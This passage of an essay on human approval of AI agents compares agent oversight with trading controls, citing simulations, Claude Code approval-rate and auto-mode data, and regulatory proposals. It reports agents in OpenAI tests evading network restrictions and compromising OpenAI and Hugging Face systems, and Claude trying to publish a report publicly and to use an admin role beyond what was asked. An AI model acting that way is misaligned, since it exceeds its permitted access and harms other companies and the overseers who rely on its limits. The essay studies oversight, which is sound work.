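The owners of these agents would have had time to approve each sale. They might not have rejected many, because selling looks sensible to anyone who believes the headline. But people answer at different times, and that alone could have helped. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13 per cent of runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97 per cent.

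Automatic controls worked much better in the simulation. One froze new orders after a sharp fall without any input from the language model, and another capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading after a 3 per cent loss. Together they kept the outside crash at 9.2 per cent, even when the agents made decisions every minute. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to single shares never started in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the price fell gradually enough for the permitted range to fall with it.

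The simulated market was about as thin as the market for a little-traded share, and it would take more agents to crash a deeper one. The result still matters because published designs lack the controls. None of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without the language model. They consider this omission below the standard that Rule 15c3-5 and EU law set for other trading algorithms. A broker must still check an agent's orders before they reach the market, but a credit limit does not stop customers from selling shares they own.

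### Selling and bargaining

One experiment has already produced the conditions for a speed race among shopping agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents ask businesses' agents for offers. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When hiring a contractor, even OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model that spread its choices most evenly, took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

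Suppose a contractor would make 200 dollars on a job, and a person spends three minutes checking each offer before it goes out. At 30 dollars an hour, the check costs 1.50 dollars. If the delay moves the offer from first place to third, the contractor's chance of getting the job falls by 46.7 percentage points, which costs an average of 93 dollars. As with sniping, the delay costs far more than the reviewer's wage.

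But the buyer's agent creates this prize by failing to compare offers, and its developer can correct that. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book travel and similar services, treats the bias as something a model must overcome before its other preferences mean anything. The marketplace could also collect offers for five minutes and show them all together, which is effectively a batch auction. The contractor could then have every offer checked without losing business. Unlike a stock exchange that sells speed, a marketplace that charges a commission on sales might gain from the better matches this would produce.

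In a negotiation between two parties, neither can take the deal until the other agrees, so answering first usually brings no advantage. But time can still be short. *Choose Your Agent* used a bargaining game with 60-second turns. It rejected a slightly stronger model because it took more than 40 seconds to respond, and chose one that averaged 10.55 seconds. That left a player almost 50 seconds to consider the model's advice.

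High-frequency negotiation would not necessarily end human approval. Two agents could exchange a thousand offers in a minute and then present one contract for their owners to sign. The owners would not see each offer, but an offer has little effect until someone accepts it. The owners would lose this final decision if rival bidders' agents could sign immediately, as when several agents compete for the last hotel room.

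### Defending a network

In cyber defence, speed can decide the outcome. If an intruder copies two gigabytes of data a minute, a five-minute wait for approval lets the intruder take ten gigabytes. Review was too expensive in routine quoting because each action was worth so little. In cyber defence the loss may be enormous, so expense does not rule out review.

Just as a market maker could let a program cancel orders but not place them, a network defender could let an agent disconnect a suspicious computer at once and have a person decide when to reconnect it. This works only if disconnecting the wrong computer does little harm, which may not be true in a hospital.

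In the best-known incident of 2026, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had two months to act, far longer than any approval would have taken, but lacked the understanding to do so.

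### Approval in software work

The best data on how people approve agents' actions come from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. It can edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and originally asked permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

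Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a figure from earlier in 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97 per cent. Many users had stopped reviewing requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

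People also approved individual actions less often as they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, which summarises the same Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, as risk managers do in trading.

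These users gave up approval because there were too many requests and because the agent stopped work while it waited, not because they were racing anyone to run a command. Human approval ended for the same reasons in most trading, including for the wholesalers' orders that nobody else could reach.

A programmer who spends three seconds on each approval request can read 200 in ten minutes, which costs only about 10 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. Waiting for an answer takes longer, particularly if an agent stops at its first request in the evening and nobody answers until morning. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced their approvals with an automated check completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Some of the difference may be because more productive teams adopted the check first.

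### How much human approval caught

Anthropic's auto mode uses a language model to judge each action and block dangerous ones. To compare it with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Cases out of 1,053 |
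|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The human testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Using both would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing. They also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

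The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic sells the product and gains from longer uninterrupted sessions. But the gap is so large that neither is likely to explain all of it. Anthropic also found less unintended serious harm in real sessions with auto mode, 2.4 per cent against 6.3 per cent with manual approval. That comparison is weaker because it covers only sessions a safety system had already flagged and because users chose their own mode.

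Users paid much more attention when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. The rejections show that people read the plans, though not that they catch dangerous ones, since a user may simply have wanted something else. A person can judge a plan without watching every command, just as an investor can question a large purchase without reading every order.

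*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same decline in attention "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who rely on AI for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee it. They want developers to design agents around what human overseers need. Anthropic chose to replace most of the approvals. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for individual and team customers of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

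### Actions that are harder to check

An automated check on a share order can be simple arithmetic, but arithmetic can't show whether an AI agent's command is dangerous. Anthropic describes two cases involving Claude. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to set it up using a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked both actions, but only because it could compare them with what the user had asked for.

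A check that relies on judgement makes mistakes. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Kill switches are also harder to design for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an automatic kill switch needs a trigger that someone can specify in advance, which is difficult when the agent works in unfamiliar situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent that has published a secret can't make it secret again. Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because they had a record of every trade and authority over both parties.

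Some simple limits carry over to AI agents. An owner can cap what an agent spends, how many actions it takes in a minute and which systems it can reach. Wang and Saxena compare several fields and rate payments as the least dependent on the agent's judgement, because banks already apply transaction limits and fraud checks to every payer. They rate law as the field where harm arrives most slowly, so a lawyer has time to read a document before filing it. These ratings are their own assessment, but they suggest that the case for human approval differs a lot between fields.

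A company that can pass its losses to others has more reason to drop checks than most trading firms had. Knight Capital and Citigroup lost their own money, and a broker is liable for its clients' orders, so trading firms had some reason to be careful even without a rule. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, damaged another company's systems. Robinhood tells customers that they bear all the risk of their agents' orders, and Roberts writes that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

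### A common minimum for agents

The SEC was able to end naked access because orders reach an exchange through a broker, and the SEC regulates brokers. AI agents that trade shares still go through brokers, so US regulators could add requirements there, such as a halt that doesn't depend on a language model. So far the self-regulator FINRA has only recommended that brokers build in safeguards and work out where they need human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

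Purchases pass through banks and card companies, which could set similar limits. When Robinhood launched a credit card for agents in May, it let customers choose to approve every purchase (Robinhood, 2026). No comparable intermediary exists for an agent that writes software or sends messages. The company that supplies the agent can build in checks, as Anthropic did, but a user can turn them off or switch to a supplier with fewer.

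A minimum standard for AI agents modelled on the market access rule would require limits that the agent cannot change, a way to stop it without waiting for its model to respond, and a person responsible for both. It would not require a person to approve every action, but the law could reserve human approval for plans and irreversible actions, which are few enough for people to review. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date.

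*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes an independent registry that links each agent to a person or company. Agents would have to be registered to take part in the economy, and software would check each action against contracts and current law before the agent could act. Because this check takes time, agents without it would be faster, so the requirement would have to cover all agents. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design, and they list testing it in practice as an open question.

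The European Union's AI Act is already in place as a general law, but it assigns the duty differently from the market access rule. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Companies that use these systems must assign competent staff to oversight, but the Act does not clearly require the companies to carry out the measures the provider specifies. It is as if the SEC had required software companies to offer risk checks without clearly requiring brokers to switch them on. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, and the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

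Companies could instead agree on a minimum standard among themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house before the United States had a central bank. They suggest that AI companies start by publishing how they make decisions, which each company can do alone, and then move on to contracts and eventually laws.

However, rivals who agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to allow talks on safety. Agreeing on minimum checks restricts competition less than agreeing to slow development,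 but companies may hesitate to discuss even minimum checks while the case is open. Brokers never had to take this risk, because the SEC imposed the same checks on all of them.

Courts may also help set minimum safeguards. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A judgment could establish what one state expects of one developer, but it would come after the damage, whereas a pre-trade check stops an order before it reaches the market.
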